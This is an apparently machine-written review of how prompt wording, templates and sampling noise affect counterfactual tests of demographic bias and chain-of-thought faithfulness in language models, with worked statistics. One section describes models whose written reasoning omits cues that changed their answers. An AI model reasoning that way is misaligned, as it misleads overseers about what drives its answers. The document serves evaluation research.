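# Prompt wording and format as a noise floor for counterfactual tests of bias and faithfulness in language models

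## Counterfactual prompt tests and the need for a comparison

In a counterfactual prompt test, an experimenter changes one thing in a prompt, runs a large language model on both versions and compares the answers. Suppose a model recommends a strong painkiller for a male patient and a weaker one for a female patient with identical symptoms. The patient's sex appears to have affected the recommendation. Researchers use these tests to look for demographic bias and to check whether a model's written reasoning accurately describes what its answer depended on.

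Models also sometimes change their answers when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning, moves a line break, or runs the same prompt again. A difference between the male and female versions may therefore be due partly to sex, partly to the particular words used to change it, and partly to chance. To separate these causes, the experimenter needs to know how often answers change under edits that should not matter.

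### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that, given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The prompt is the text at the start of this process. To get a multiple-choice answer, one can let the model write a letter, which is picked according to these probabilities, or compare the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token.

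How the software picks depends on a setting called temperature. The model first produces a raw score, or logit, for each candidate token. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the standard formula that turns the scores into probabilities, where y is a token's logit and T the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, A with a logit of 2 and B with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks A 73% of the time. At 0.5 it picks A 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. As the temperature falls towards zero, A's share approaches 100%. At zero, the software always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

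At any temperature above zero, the answer is a random draw. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, should make the draw repeatable. In practice, neither a fixed seed nor a temperature of zero guarantees the same output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models under greedy decoding on different types and numbers of graphics processors and got different text from the same prompt. Rounding caused the differences, because the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which the processor adds the terms. When two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one the model picks.

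Small differences matter more in models that write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes the answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one chance substitution early in the reasoning can lead to a different argument and conclusion.

Experimenters usually generate test prompts from a template, which is fixed wording and layout with slots for test items or attributes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used a template with an instruction to act as an emergency physician, a required answer format, and a line such as "Patient: a 38-year-old Black woman." The slots were age, race and sex, and filling them in every combination produced prompts that differed only in the patient's identity. But the fixed part of the template is arbitrary. Another team would have phrased the instruction differently or listed the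 drugs in another order, and might have got different answers.

### Bias tests and faithfulness tests

A targeted edit is a change to a prompt that is meant to alter only one factor. A meaning-preserving edit changes the wording, punctuation, order or layout of a prompt but should leave the right answer the same.

In a bias test, the targeted edit changes a demographic attribute and the outcome is a decision. Young and Matthews presented each clinical case under eight identities, combining four races with two sexes, and compared the severity rating and choice of painkiller with those for a White man with the same complaint. *MedEqualQA* (2025) changes only the pronouns, across three sets of about 23,000 medical examples each. It compares the written reasoning as well as the answers, since two runs can reach the same answer while citing different factors. Designers of medical tests have to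 choose their cases carefully, because sex is relevant to many diagnoses and a model that ignored it in those cases would make worse ones.

Faithfulness tests check whether a model's chain of thought reflects, roughly, what its answer depended on. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) defines this in terms of prediction. Its instructions tell the model that a simulator will read the reasoning and try to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question, such as one with a hint added or a piece of evidence removed. By that standard, reasoning is unfaithful if it omits a factor that a reader would need to predict that answer.

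The more common test uses a cue, which is text added to a prompt that points to a particular answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure, although it argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. The experimenter asks the model each question twice, first without the cue and then with the cue in front. The analysis keeps only the questions on which the model switches to the cued answer. A second language model then judges whether the reasoning for each of those questions mentions the cue. The verbalisation rate is the share that does. If the model switches to the cued answer on 40 of 200 questions, and its reasoning mentions the cue in 10 of those 40, the verbalisation rate is 25% and the other 30 cases are counted as unfaithful.

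Bias tests and faithfulness tests both rest on the inference that if an answer changes after an edit, the edited factor caused the change. When that inference is wrong, a bias test overstates discrimination, and a faithfulness test penalizes the reasoning for leaving out a hint that had no influence. Some of those 40 answers would have switched without the hint.

### Flip rate, log-odds and noise floor

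The flip rate is the share of items whose answer differs between two versions of the prompt. If a gender swap changes the answer on 30 of 200 patient descriptions, the flip rate is 15%. The rate ignores the direction of the changes, so it is the same whether all 30 go against women or 15 go each way.

Log-odds are a finer measure than the flip rate. They are the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other, so zero means the two are equally likely. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85. The log-odds fall considerably, from about 2.9 to about 1.7, but "yes" is still much more likely, so the flip rate under greedy decoding stays at zero. Computing log-odds requires the model's token probabilities, which, as Yang and colleagues point out, closed models such as Claude do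 not supply.

The noise floor is how much answers or scores change when a prompt is repeated or edited in ways that should not matter. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 each time it is given a particular patient description. Two runs of the identical prompt will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so a targeted edit with no effect would also produce an 18% flip rate on such descriptions.

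Real noise floors are about that size. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran identical clinical prompts six to ten times on each of six models and recorded how often pairs of runs led to different actions. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across models. Young and Matthews cite their own earlier audit, in which swapping the patient's gender in emergency triage flipped between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. The two studies used different tasks and largely different systems, so one range can't be subtracted from the other. But a reader given only a flip rate of 12% can't tell whether it is about five times that model's noise floor or about half of it.

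Other measures also have a noise floor. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a test in which language models answer surveys as if they were particular people, and the researchers change one field of a person's profile, such as gender or education. With 100 profiles, the absolute value of the standardised effect size is about 0.09 even if the change has no effect, because taking absolute values stops random positive and negative differences from cancelling out.

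### The MedQA gender swap

Yang and colleagues criticize counterfactual testing because every targeted edit changes both an attribute and the text that expresses it, and models react to text. Changing a patient's gender in a prompt, for example, requires changing words. Their opening experiment shows how much of an apparent gender effect can disappear once a comparison is added.

They used MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions that pair a short clinical vignette with four possible answers. They removed questions where gender is clinically relevant and questions that do not ask for a diagnosis. This left 919 vignettes, none of which involved gender in a clinically relevant way, so the answers should not depend on it. They swapped every gendered term ("he" for "she", "male" for "female") and counted how many answers changed. For comparison, they had another language model paraphrase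 one randomly chosen sentence in each original vignette, changing about the same share of tokens as the gender swap. They tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning smaller models trained on its output, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Flip rate after gender swap | Flip rate after paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

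Yang and colleagues computed the p-values with a bootstrap. They drew 919 vignettes at random with replacement, computed both flip rates on that draw, and repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of draws in which the gender swap did not flip more answers than the paraphrase.

For the 8B model, the gender swap flipped the answer in 137 vignettes and the paraphrase in 130, a difference that vanished or reversed in 27% of the draws. Rewording a sentence changes nearly as many answers as swapping the patient's gender, so the swap's 14.9% flip rate does not support the conclusion that roughly one diagnosis in seven depends on whether the patient is a man or a woman, as it would have seemed to without the comparison. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the whole distribution over the answer options and so registers shifts too small to change the answer, was also similar,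 at 0.101 for the swap and 0.096 for the paraphrase (p = 0.285).

Gender may still influence this model, because similar flip rates do not mean that the same vignettes flipped, or that they flipped in the same way. Gender swaps could push answers consistently towards one kind of diagnosis while paraphrases scatter them, and the two rates would look the same as they do here. Subtracting one rate from the other also does not isolate a "gender part" of 0.8 points. In addition, a small rewording of a clinical text can shift the emphasis or make a symptom sound more serious, which ought to affect the answer. Paraphrases that do this would inflate the baseline and hide real effects. Yang and colleagues accept this and ask readers to take a null result as "indistinguishable from the baseline", which is a weaker claim than "no effect".

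The 70B model flipped less often under both edits, but in this model the swap caused more flips than the paraphrase (68 against 55). The Jensen–Shannon divergence was also higher for the swap (0.041 against 0.032, p = 0.016). This is some evidence, though not strong, that the larger model responds to gender beyond its response to rewording. Correcting for having tested two models would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, which only the divergence meets. The excess is also only thirteen vignettes in 919, and the count doesn't show whether men or women fare worse, or whether the changed answers were right before or after the swap.

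Ranking the models by how often a gender swap flips the diagnosis is misleading. The 8B model looks twice as sensitive to gender as the 70B model, but only the 70B model shows detectably more flips after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. The 8B model's 14.1% flip rate under paraphrasing is still a concern for clinical use, because rephrasing a sentence changes the diagnosis in one case out of seven, whatever the patient's gender.

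A counterfactual test can be compared with a paraphrase or with a rerun of the unchanged prompt. The MedQA experiment did not include reruns, so its 14.1% may mix the effect of rewording with ordinary randomness in the output. Reruns alone, however, can set the noise floor too low. When Bellibatlu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, three of the four models they ran on their own hardware gave the same answer each time a prompt was repeated. Against a floor of zero, a single flip after a gender swap would count as an excess, even if moving a comma would have caused the same flip. Using a paraphrase guards against this, but it leaves the rest of the template unchanged, and a group difference found with one template may shrink or reverse with another.

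An excess of thirteen vignettes can be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice, while a small study can miss an excess that does matter. How far must an effect exceed the background instability to count as evidence of bias or unfaithful reasoning, and which instability should it be compared with?

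## How much bias scores move when only the wording changes

Wording noise is the variation in a bias score across prompts that say the same thing differently. A researcher measures it by rewording a bias test's prompt, keeping the groups and the question the same, and recomputing the score. Some rewrites have changed the score by a fraction of a point, while others have reversed which group comes off worse. Whether the change counts as noise depends on what the researcher rewrote.

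Changing a prompt's layout, such as its capitalization, line breaks or answer labels, doesn't change its meaning. Rewording it usually doesn't either, although a different synonym or preposition can change the meaning more than the editor intended. Replacing an answer scale of 0 to 9.9 with one of 1 to 5 keeps the judgement the same but gives the model different numbers to choose from. Adding worked examples or a new instruction changes the task. If a score moves after someone adds an instruction, the model may just be following it.

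### Rewording published templates

Much of the evidence from before 2025 concerns models that classify text or fill in blanks. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from four published bias tests by hand and recomputed each test's own measure with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They changed tenses, switched between active and passive voice, added punctuation and swapped in synonyms. The new versions had to "convey something similar in meaning" but did not have to be exact paraphrases.

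One test measures sentiment with sentences such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]." The model gives each sentence a probability of being positive, and a paired t-test checks whether sentences about men and women differ on average. Each template falls into one of three categories: higher scores for men, higher scores for women, or no significant difference. Of the 40 reworded templates, 13 landed in a different category from their original. Only one of those 13 switched from favouring men to favouring women. Nine lost significance and three gained it, which can happen after a tiny change in the average if the original was close to the threshold. Of all 40, 28 gave men significantly higher scores. A researcher who used a single template might have missed the gap, but if they found one, they would almost certainly have got its direction right.

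The direction of the bias was much less stable in a test of logical inference. The model receives a premise such as "A doctor ate an apple" and a hypothesis such as "A woman ate an apple", and classifies the hypothesis as proved by the premise, contradicted by it, or neither ("neutral"). The right answer is always "neutral", because the premise does not give the doctor's sex. The bias score is the share of neutral answers for hypotheses about women minus the share for hypotheses about men. With the original template it was -0.114, so neutral answers were 11.4 percentage points less common for women. When Seshadri and colleagues put both sentences in the passive ("An apple was eaten by a doctor"), the score changed to +0.175.

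That swing is a template-specific bias shift, the part of a measured group difference that would change under a different template. The published test had about two million sentence pairs but only one template. More pairs make the estimate for that template more precise but give no information about results under other templates.

The same test produced the paper's largest reported fall in bias, 81%, using a second version of the measure that averages the model's probability for "neutral" instead of counting answers. The gap went from -0.037 with the original template to an average of 0.007 over three reworded ones. The 81% describes only the gap's size, but the gap also changed sign, and three templates are few to average over.

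For toxicity detection, the model labels sentences as toxic or harmless, and the test checks whether it makes more mistakes on sentences that mention some groups. *FPR* is the share of harmless sentences that the model wrongly flags, and *FPR<sub>i</sub>* is the same share among sentences that mention group *i*. The measure adds up the differences over all groups:

$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{i \in I} |FPR - FPR_i|$$

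A matching sum, FNED, covers toxic sentences that the model misses. Rewording five templates in 43 ways lowered the FPED from 7.69 to 5.78 and more than doubled the FNED, from 1.22 to 2.77. But both totals depend mostly on one template, which supplied about 72,000 of the 75,700 test sentences.

The biggest changes came from a fill-in-the-blank test built on the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]." The test measures the percentage of character traits that make a male word more likely in the first slot relative to a female one, after correcting for each word's baseline probability. For negative traits, this was 21% with the original template and 55% on average over four reworded ones, which is the 162% rise reported in the paper's abstract. An even split would be 50%, so the model looked closer to balanced on average with the reworded templates. The spread among those templates is more worrying,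 since changing "is" to "was" gave 71% and changing it to "can be described as" gave 3%.

Part of that spread may arise because the test records only whether each trait falls above or below zero. If many traits are near zero, a small shift in one direction can change the sign of many at once. "Was" also differs somewhat in meaning from "is".

### Instructions, examples and debiasing text

Research on newer models has relied heavily on BBQ, a bias benchmark of multiple-choice questions. In one item, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was. The options are the man, the woman and "not enough information", which is correct. Another version adds a sentence that identifies the secretary, sometimes in line with the stereotype and sometimes against it.

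When the context is ambiguous, the bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of anti-stereotyped ones. If a model gives 30 stereotyped, 20 anti-stereotyped and 50 "not enough information" answers, its score is 10. When the context settles the question, the score is the model's accuracy where the facts fit the stereotype minus its accuracy where they contradict it.

Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested 26 open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on BBQ in ten formats. The formats differed in the wording of the task instruction and in whether the option letters were upper or lower case, and two formats had no instruction. They took the letter with the highest probability as the answer, so random sampling did not affect the results. For each model, they reported the gap between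 its highest and lowest score.

For gender questions with ambiguous contexts, the gap between the best and worst of ten formats ranged from 2.5 points for Llama2-7B to 21.8 for Gemma2-2B-Instruct, with a median of about 7 on a scale from -100 to 100. Many published differences between models are no larger than 7 points. Two formats picked at random would usually differ by less than the best and worst of ten.

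Adding four worked examples to the prompt did not reliably narrow the gap between formats. It cut Gemma2-2B-Instruct's gap to 1.8 points but widened Mistral-7B's from 11.7 to 20.3. The median gap barely changed, and the gap grew in 10 of the 26 models. Adding examples changes the task, but the formats compared all had the same examples, so the remaining gaps still reflect the choice of format.

For buyers who want the least biased model, rankings matter more than scores. Hida and colleagues compared the model rankings from each pair of prompt formats using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Without worked examples, τ ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 for ambiguous contexts and from -0.09 to 0.71 for contexts that settle the question, so in the worst case the two formats' rankings were almost unrelated. With examples, no pair fell below 0.5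 on either score.

A format that lowers one kind of bias can raise another. When prompts included worked examples, the formats that gave Gemma2-9B-Instruct lower gender bias tended to give it higher religious bias (a correlation of -0.80). Most of the models did not show this pattern, but a team that chose its format by gender bias alone could miss a rise in religious bias.

Hida and colleagues also tried 12 debiasing sentences, such as "Note that the sentence does not rely on stereotypes," and compared how the sentences ranked by effect under each format. For Gemma2-2B, on questions that the context settles, τ between formats ranged from 0.51 to -0.45, so a sentence that worked well in one format could be among the worst in another. For Gemma2-9B-Instruct, the range on these questions was wider, from 0.70 to -0.68, but on ambiguous questions τ was at least 0.54 for every pair of formats.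 These shifts are a reason to test any debiasing sentence in more than one format before relying on it. They don't count as wording noise in the bias score, because a debiasing sentence is supposed to change the answers.

### Prepositions, dialect and style

Hida's team varied the text around the questions but kept the questions fixed. Sclar and colleagues had earlier changed only formatting and found that outputs varied on instruction-following tasks. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) wanted edits closer to how people write, so they reworded the contexts of BBQ's gender-identity questions. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 either swap prepositions or convert standard American English into African American English. They tested 12 open models, all from older families such as Llama 2 and OPT, on the original and the four new versions.

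Across the five versions, the bias score varied by 0.5 to 6.3 points for ambiguous contexts and by 3.6 to 8.1 for settled ones, depending on the model. Accuracy varied far more, by roughly 20 to 25 points. The accuracy figures are hard to trust, because Chataigner and colleagues discarded faulty paraphrases and so left different questions in each version. The original set had 1,872 examples and one of the dialect sets only 596. All 12 models show almost the same range in accuracy, which is more likely if the mix of questions changed than if each model was reacting to different prepositions.

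A second measure, Fleiss' kappa, avoids this problem because it uses only questions present in all five versions. Kappa is 1 when a model's answers agree completely across versions and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It ranged from 0.09 for Llama-2-13B-chat to 0.36 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, so individual answers were very unstable, even where the overall bias score moved little.

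Some of the edits changed the meaning. Human reviewers accepted 82% of DeepSeek's preposition swaps and 89% of GPT-4o's. One faulty swap changed "the family with young kids" to "the family for young kids" and still passed the automatic check. The dialect edits into African American English also suggest something about who is speaking, so a model that answers differently may be showing bias rather than just sensitivity to wording.

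*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) avoids machine paraphrases of the test items because the paraphrasing model could add its own biases. It instead uses three versions each of the prompt's header, instructions and footer, and two orders for the parts, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 prompts per item. This design controls meaning more tightly but cannot detect sensitivity to the wording of the items themselves.

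*Unmasking Style Sensitivity* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how writing style affects bias scores. Its main test was CrowS-Pairs, 1,508 pairs of sentences in which one expresses a stereotype and the other replaces the group. The researchers compute the probability the model assigns to the words that the two sentences share. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which that probability is higher for the stereotypical sentence, so an unbiased model would score 50%. The researchers rewrote the sentences in a more formal or informal style, and three annotators checked that the meaning had not changed. In other versions, they added a neutral opening, such as "It's worth noting that:", or an exclamation mark.

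Informal rewriting lowered the average score in all eight models, by 4.1 to 8.3 points. LLaMA-2-13B's average, for example, fell from 67.2% to 58.9%. Formal rewriting also lowered every model's average, by 1.7 to 7.8 points. The neutral openings and the exclamation marks moved the averages by less than 2 points either way.

If rewriting only added random variation, some models' scores would have risen. The consistent fall means that style shifts the score in a known direction, and averaging over many informal prompts would not remove the shift. The cause is less clear. Models may associate stereotypes less strongly with informal language, but scores would also move towards 50% if rewriting introduced small accidental differences between the two sentences of a pair.

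Scores in some categories moved more than the averages. Formal rewriting cut OPT-2.7B's score for stereotypes about physical appearance by 27.6 points, from 74.6% to 47.0%. Only 63 of the pairs concern appearance, so about 17 pairs account for the fall. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to style, but their averages give mixed support for this. Informal rewriting changed the average score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 more than that of the 7-billion-parameter version, but among the three OPT models, it changed the largest model's score the least.

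The neutral openings had a larger effect on WinoBias, which asks a model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Its bias score is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. On one of its two sentence types, adding "It's important to acknowledge that:" raised OPT-13B's score from 11.2 to 24.3 points, but Mistral-7B's only from 11.3 to 12.0. A noise floor measured on one model or benchmark therefore may not hold for another.

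When a test samples its answers, some of this movement would occur even without a change in wording. In *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), a Filipino version of BBQ, bias scores on a single prompt ranged from -1 to 1 across runs with different random seeds. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), 10.5% of items changed across three wordings, compared with 6.3% across three identical calls.

### Reward models and rating scales in 2026

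Most of the models above are old or small. Two 2026 studies of systems that output scores or probabilities instead of text tested whether their own bias findings depended on the template.

Reward models score a language model's responses during training so that it learns to produce higher-scoring ones. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, examined five of them closely with StereoSet. Each StereoSet item has a short context, such as "My professor is a Hispanic man", followed by a stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or irrelevant continuation. Their main template gave the reward model the context with no instruction. As a check, they added the instruction "Continue the following text with one more sentence."

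With that sentence, the reward model InternLM2-7B preferred the anti-stereotyped continuation in 45% of pairs, down from 59%. In log-odds, its score changed sign, from 0.373 to -0.220. For the other four models, the scores for gender, profession and race kept their signs wherever they differed from zero.

The reversal looks less like noise given that InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotyped one in 56% of pairs without the instruction and only 13% with it. The context alone may not have made clear that the response should continue the text. If so, part of the apparent avoidance of stereotypes came from a poorly specified task.

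Ghazaryan and Dönmez also reworded a test of moral judgement. The original prompt asked "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" and offered two situations as possible responses, although neither answers the question. When they asked for a description of a pleasant situation instead, the largest model's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%. The second template is better, and averaging its results with those of the first would weaken the measurement.

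Adding an instruction also changed results on WinoGender, where the reward model compares sentences that differ only in a pronoun. Between 9% and 32% of decisions changed, depending on the model. Skywork-8B preferred the male version in 73% of pairs without the instruction and 61% with it. It still preferred the male version more often, but the effect in log-odds fell by more than half.

Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, studied decision models, which assign a probability to each label on a list instead of writing an answer. In one task, the model rates the average intelligence of people at a given location from 0.0 to 9.9. It has no legitimate basis for these ratings, and they should not follow local living conditions. The researchers used infant mortality as a stand-in for poverty. A negative correlation between the ratings and infant mortality means that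 the model tends to give lower ratings to places where infant mortality is higher.

A repeat of the test used 500 locations, four changed templates and two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and TypeSafe's Jev-1.14. The table gives results first for prompts with coordinates, then for those with place names. Jev-1.14 answered every question.

| Template | GPT-6 Luna, correlation | GPT-6 Luna, questions answered | Jev-1.14, correlation |
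|---|---|---|---|
| Original | -0.48 / -0.62 | 90% / 88% | -0.75 / -0.90 |
| Reworded introduction | -0.41 / -0.42 | 96% / 79% | -0.75 / -0.89 |
| Paraphrased topic | -0.58 / -0.60 | 100% / 92% | -0.73 / -0.83 |
| Scale of 1 to 5 | -0.21 / -0.31 | 83% / 83% | -0.72 / -0.86 |
| Reversed scale | -0.49 / -0.01 | 39% / 64% | -0.76 / -0.87 |

Jev-1.14's bias hardly depends on the template. GPT-6 Luna's varies more, but the correlation stays clearly negative under both changes of wording. Changing the answer scale has the largest effect. When the prompt gave coordinates, reversing the scale so that 0.0 meant the highest intelligence raised refusals from 10% to 61%, but barely changed the correlation among the locations the model still rated. With place names, the reversed scale eliminated the correlation.

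Refusals can make a model look fairer than it is. The benchmark's bias score multiplies the correlation by the average spread of the ratings and by the square of the share of questions answered. A drop from 90% to 39% answered lowers the squared term from 0.81 to 0.15, which alone cuts the bias score by more than a factor of five, even though the remaining ratings correlate with infant mortality as strongly as before. A report on template sensitivity should therefore give the refusal rate and the correlation separately.

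Reversing the scale may change more than the wording, although Wongso and colleagues describe all four changes as meaning-preserving. As a control, they also asked the models to rate infant mortality, which has a factual answer. Jev-1.14 did this well with the other templates. With the reversed scale, it spread its probability almost evenly over the labels, and the correlation between its ratings and the true figures fell to -0.17 with coordinates and -0.10 with place names. The reversed scale made the task harder even for a factual question, so the resulting change in a bias score should not count as wording noise.

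### How much of the instability comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose a template asks the model to reply "I have chosen option B". A scorer that uses only the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token checks the wrong position, because the model would begin with "I". Free-text scoring can also mark down correct answers. On one common measure of word overlap, "Fifty years" gets half marks when the expected answer is "50 years". A new template can therefore lower the score without changing the meaning of the model's answer.

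To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, using greedy decoding. The benchmarks covered science, mathematics, reading and factual questions, and none measured bias. The templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of the reply. They scored the output with conventional automatic methods, which for multiple-choice questions meant comparing the probabilities of the options. They also gave a second language model the question, the correct answer and each written reply, and asked whether the reply matched the correct answer.

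On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the average correlation between templates in how they ranked the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the conventional scoring software recognises equivalent expressions, rankings were equally stable under both methods. Human annotators checked a sample and largely agreed with the judge.

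The annotators' results also limit the argument, because individual answers changed even though accuracy stayed steady. For 73% of the questions, the answers to all 12 templates were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, correctness varied with the template, and on GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the science sets, the figure was 48%. Accuracy stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but a flip rate counts changes in both directions. These percentages are not flip rates, since twelve templates give an answer more chances to change than a single paraphrase would, but they suggest that many answers could still change in a counterfactual test.

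Among bias scores, the argument of Hua and colleagues applies most directly to Hida's BBQ results, because those scores are based on the probabilities of the option letters. An instruction-tuned model that tends to begin its answer with a full sentence could get a misleading score in some formats. The distortion is probably smaller than in Hua's tests, since Hida's formats differ less: all of them label the options with letters and end with "Answer:". Checking this would require letting the models write their answers and having a judge identify which person each answer names.

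The other measures leave less for a judge to correct. CrowS-Pairs compares the probabilities of whole sentences, and the fill-in-the-blank test compares the probabilities of words, so there is no written answer for a scorer to misread. These probabilities may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in conversation, but that is a question of the test's validity rather than of scoring error. Training uses a reward model's score directly, and a decision model's probabilities are its output, so a template that changes either one changes the system's behaviour.

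When a model must name a person or pick a treatment, rewording the prompt can change the measured bias for two reasons. A rigid parser may misread an unusual reply or drop a refusal, or the model may actually make a different choice. A better judge would fix only the parsing errors. The bias score can also change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model correctly answers "not enough information" on 90% of ambiguous BBQ questions with each of two templates. If its errors are all stereotyped with one template and all anti-stereotyped with the other, its bias score moves from +10 to -10.

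## Separating repeat runs, wording and templates

Even with sound scoring, a measured group difference contains three kinds of variation. Suppose a bias test gives a model medical cases, each once with a male patient and once with a female patient, and records whether the model recommends a strong painkiller.

Sampling noise is variation between runs of the identical prompt. For example, the model may recommend a painkiller only to the male patient in one run and to both the male and female patients in the next. Changing the template adds two other kinds of variation. Item-specific wording noise is the part of the change that differs from case to case, and template-specific bias shift is the part that all the cases share. A new template might move the average gap between men and women by three points, for example, and adding more cases to the test would not remove that shift.

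Sampling noise and item-level wording noise favour men in some cases and women in others, so they largely average out over many cases, but the shift does not.

### What cancels in a paired test

Let the score be 100 if the model recommends the strong painkiller and 0 if it doesn't. For item *i* in template *t*, the scores for the two patients are

$$y^{\text{man}}_{it} = h_i + g_t + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{it}, \qquad y^{\text{woman}}_{it} = h_i + g_t - \tfrac{1}{2}d_{it}$$

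Here *h<sub>i</sub>* reflects how strongly the case itself calls for the drug, and *g<sub>t</sub>* is the template's general effect on the answers. A template that lists the strong painkiller last might lower every score, for instance. Subtracting the woman's score from the man's removes both terms and leaves the group difference *d<sub>it</sub>*, which has four parts:

$$d_{it} = \mu + a_i + b_t + e_{it}$$

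Here *μ* is the true average difference over all the items and templates the test is meant to represent. The item part *a<sub>i</sub>* is how far item *i*'s difference departs from that average, and the template part *b<sub>t</sub>* is the template-specific bias shift. The residual *e<sub>it</sub>* contains the sampling noise and the wording noise particular to the item.

Suppose the model recommends the drug to 60% of men and 55% of women with one template, and to 50% and 45% with a second. The general effect is large, since both rates fall by ten points, but the gap is still five points. With a third template the rates are 50% and 48%, so the gap shrinks to two points even though both groups get the same template.

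The general effect cancels less completely when answers are close to 0% or 100%. An increase of 0.5 in log-odds raises 50% to 62% but 95% only to 97%. A template that makes the model recommend the drug to almost everyone therefore shrinks the gap in percentage points even if the gap in log-odds stays the same.

### Why more items do not shrink the shift

When a researcher averages the differences over *n* items in one template, the item parts and residuals partly cancel each other out. But *b<sub>t</sub>* is the same number in every term, so it passes into the average unchanged. If *σ<sub>a</sub>*, *σ<sub>b</sub>* and *σ<sub>e</sub>* are the standard deviations of the three parts, and the researcher divides *n* items evenly among *k* templates, the variance of the average is

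$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k}$$

With one template, *k* is 1 and the second term stays at its full size even with a million items.

The usual standard error leaves this term out because it divides the spread of the differences by the square root of the number of items, and a shift that is the same for every item does not affect that spread. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas that treat test questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. Templates also need to be treated as a sample if the conclusion is meant to hold beyond the one tested.

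Suppose a test has 1,000 paired items, an item spread of 40 points (the item part and residual together) and a template spread of 3 points. The item spread would be 40 if about 16% of the pairs received different recommendations. A template spread of 3 is also realistic, since a spread of 2.3 points would produce roughly the median gap of about 7 points that Hida and colleagues found between the highest and lowest of ten formats.

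| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One template, ignoring the template part | √(1,600/1,000) = 1.26 points |
| One template, including it | √(1,600/1,000 + 9) = 3.26 points |
| The same 1,000 pairs over ten templates | √(1,600/1,000 + 9/10) = 1.58 points |

If the true difference is zero, a researcher using the first figure would report a significant difference about 45% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 10,000 pairs in the same template, this would rise to about 80%, because the naive standard error would fall to 0.4 points while the true one stayed just above 3.

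Spreading the same 1,000 differences over ten templates more than halves the true standard error, but the usual formula applied to all of them would still give about 1.27. To get the right figure, the researcher can average the differences within each template and divide the standard deviation of the ten averages by √10. With only ten averages, a 95% interval should extend about 2.26 standard errors either way instead of 1.96.

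These calculations treat the templates as a sample from a larger set of acceptable ones. But if a hospital will use only one template, *b<sub>t</sub>* is part of the bias its patients will encounter, and averaging over templates would hide it. The naive standard error is then appropriate, as long as the hospital tests that exact template and does not extend the result to others.

The same applies to anything else that every item shares. If a test uses one pair of names to signal gender, averaging over items will not remove any effect peculiar to those names either.

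### Separating the run from the item

Repeating each prompt several times lets researchers separate sampling noise from differences between items. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) uses the law of total variance to split total variance into prediction variance, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data variance, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the prediction variance.

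Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, which has the same structure as comparing two versions of a prompt on one model. Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems with 1,000 model answers per question, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference in a paired comparison was about 8 points with one run per question and between 2 and 4 points when averaged over many runs.

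Repeat runs are therefore valuable when questions are scarce. But in a one-template bias test, they reduce neither *b<sub>t</sub>* nor each item's own wording noise, because every run uses the same words. In the illustrative test, removing all sampling noise would still leave a standard error of at least 3 points.

### Generalizability theory

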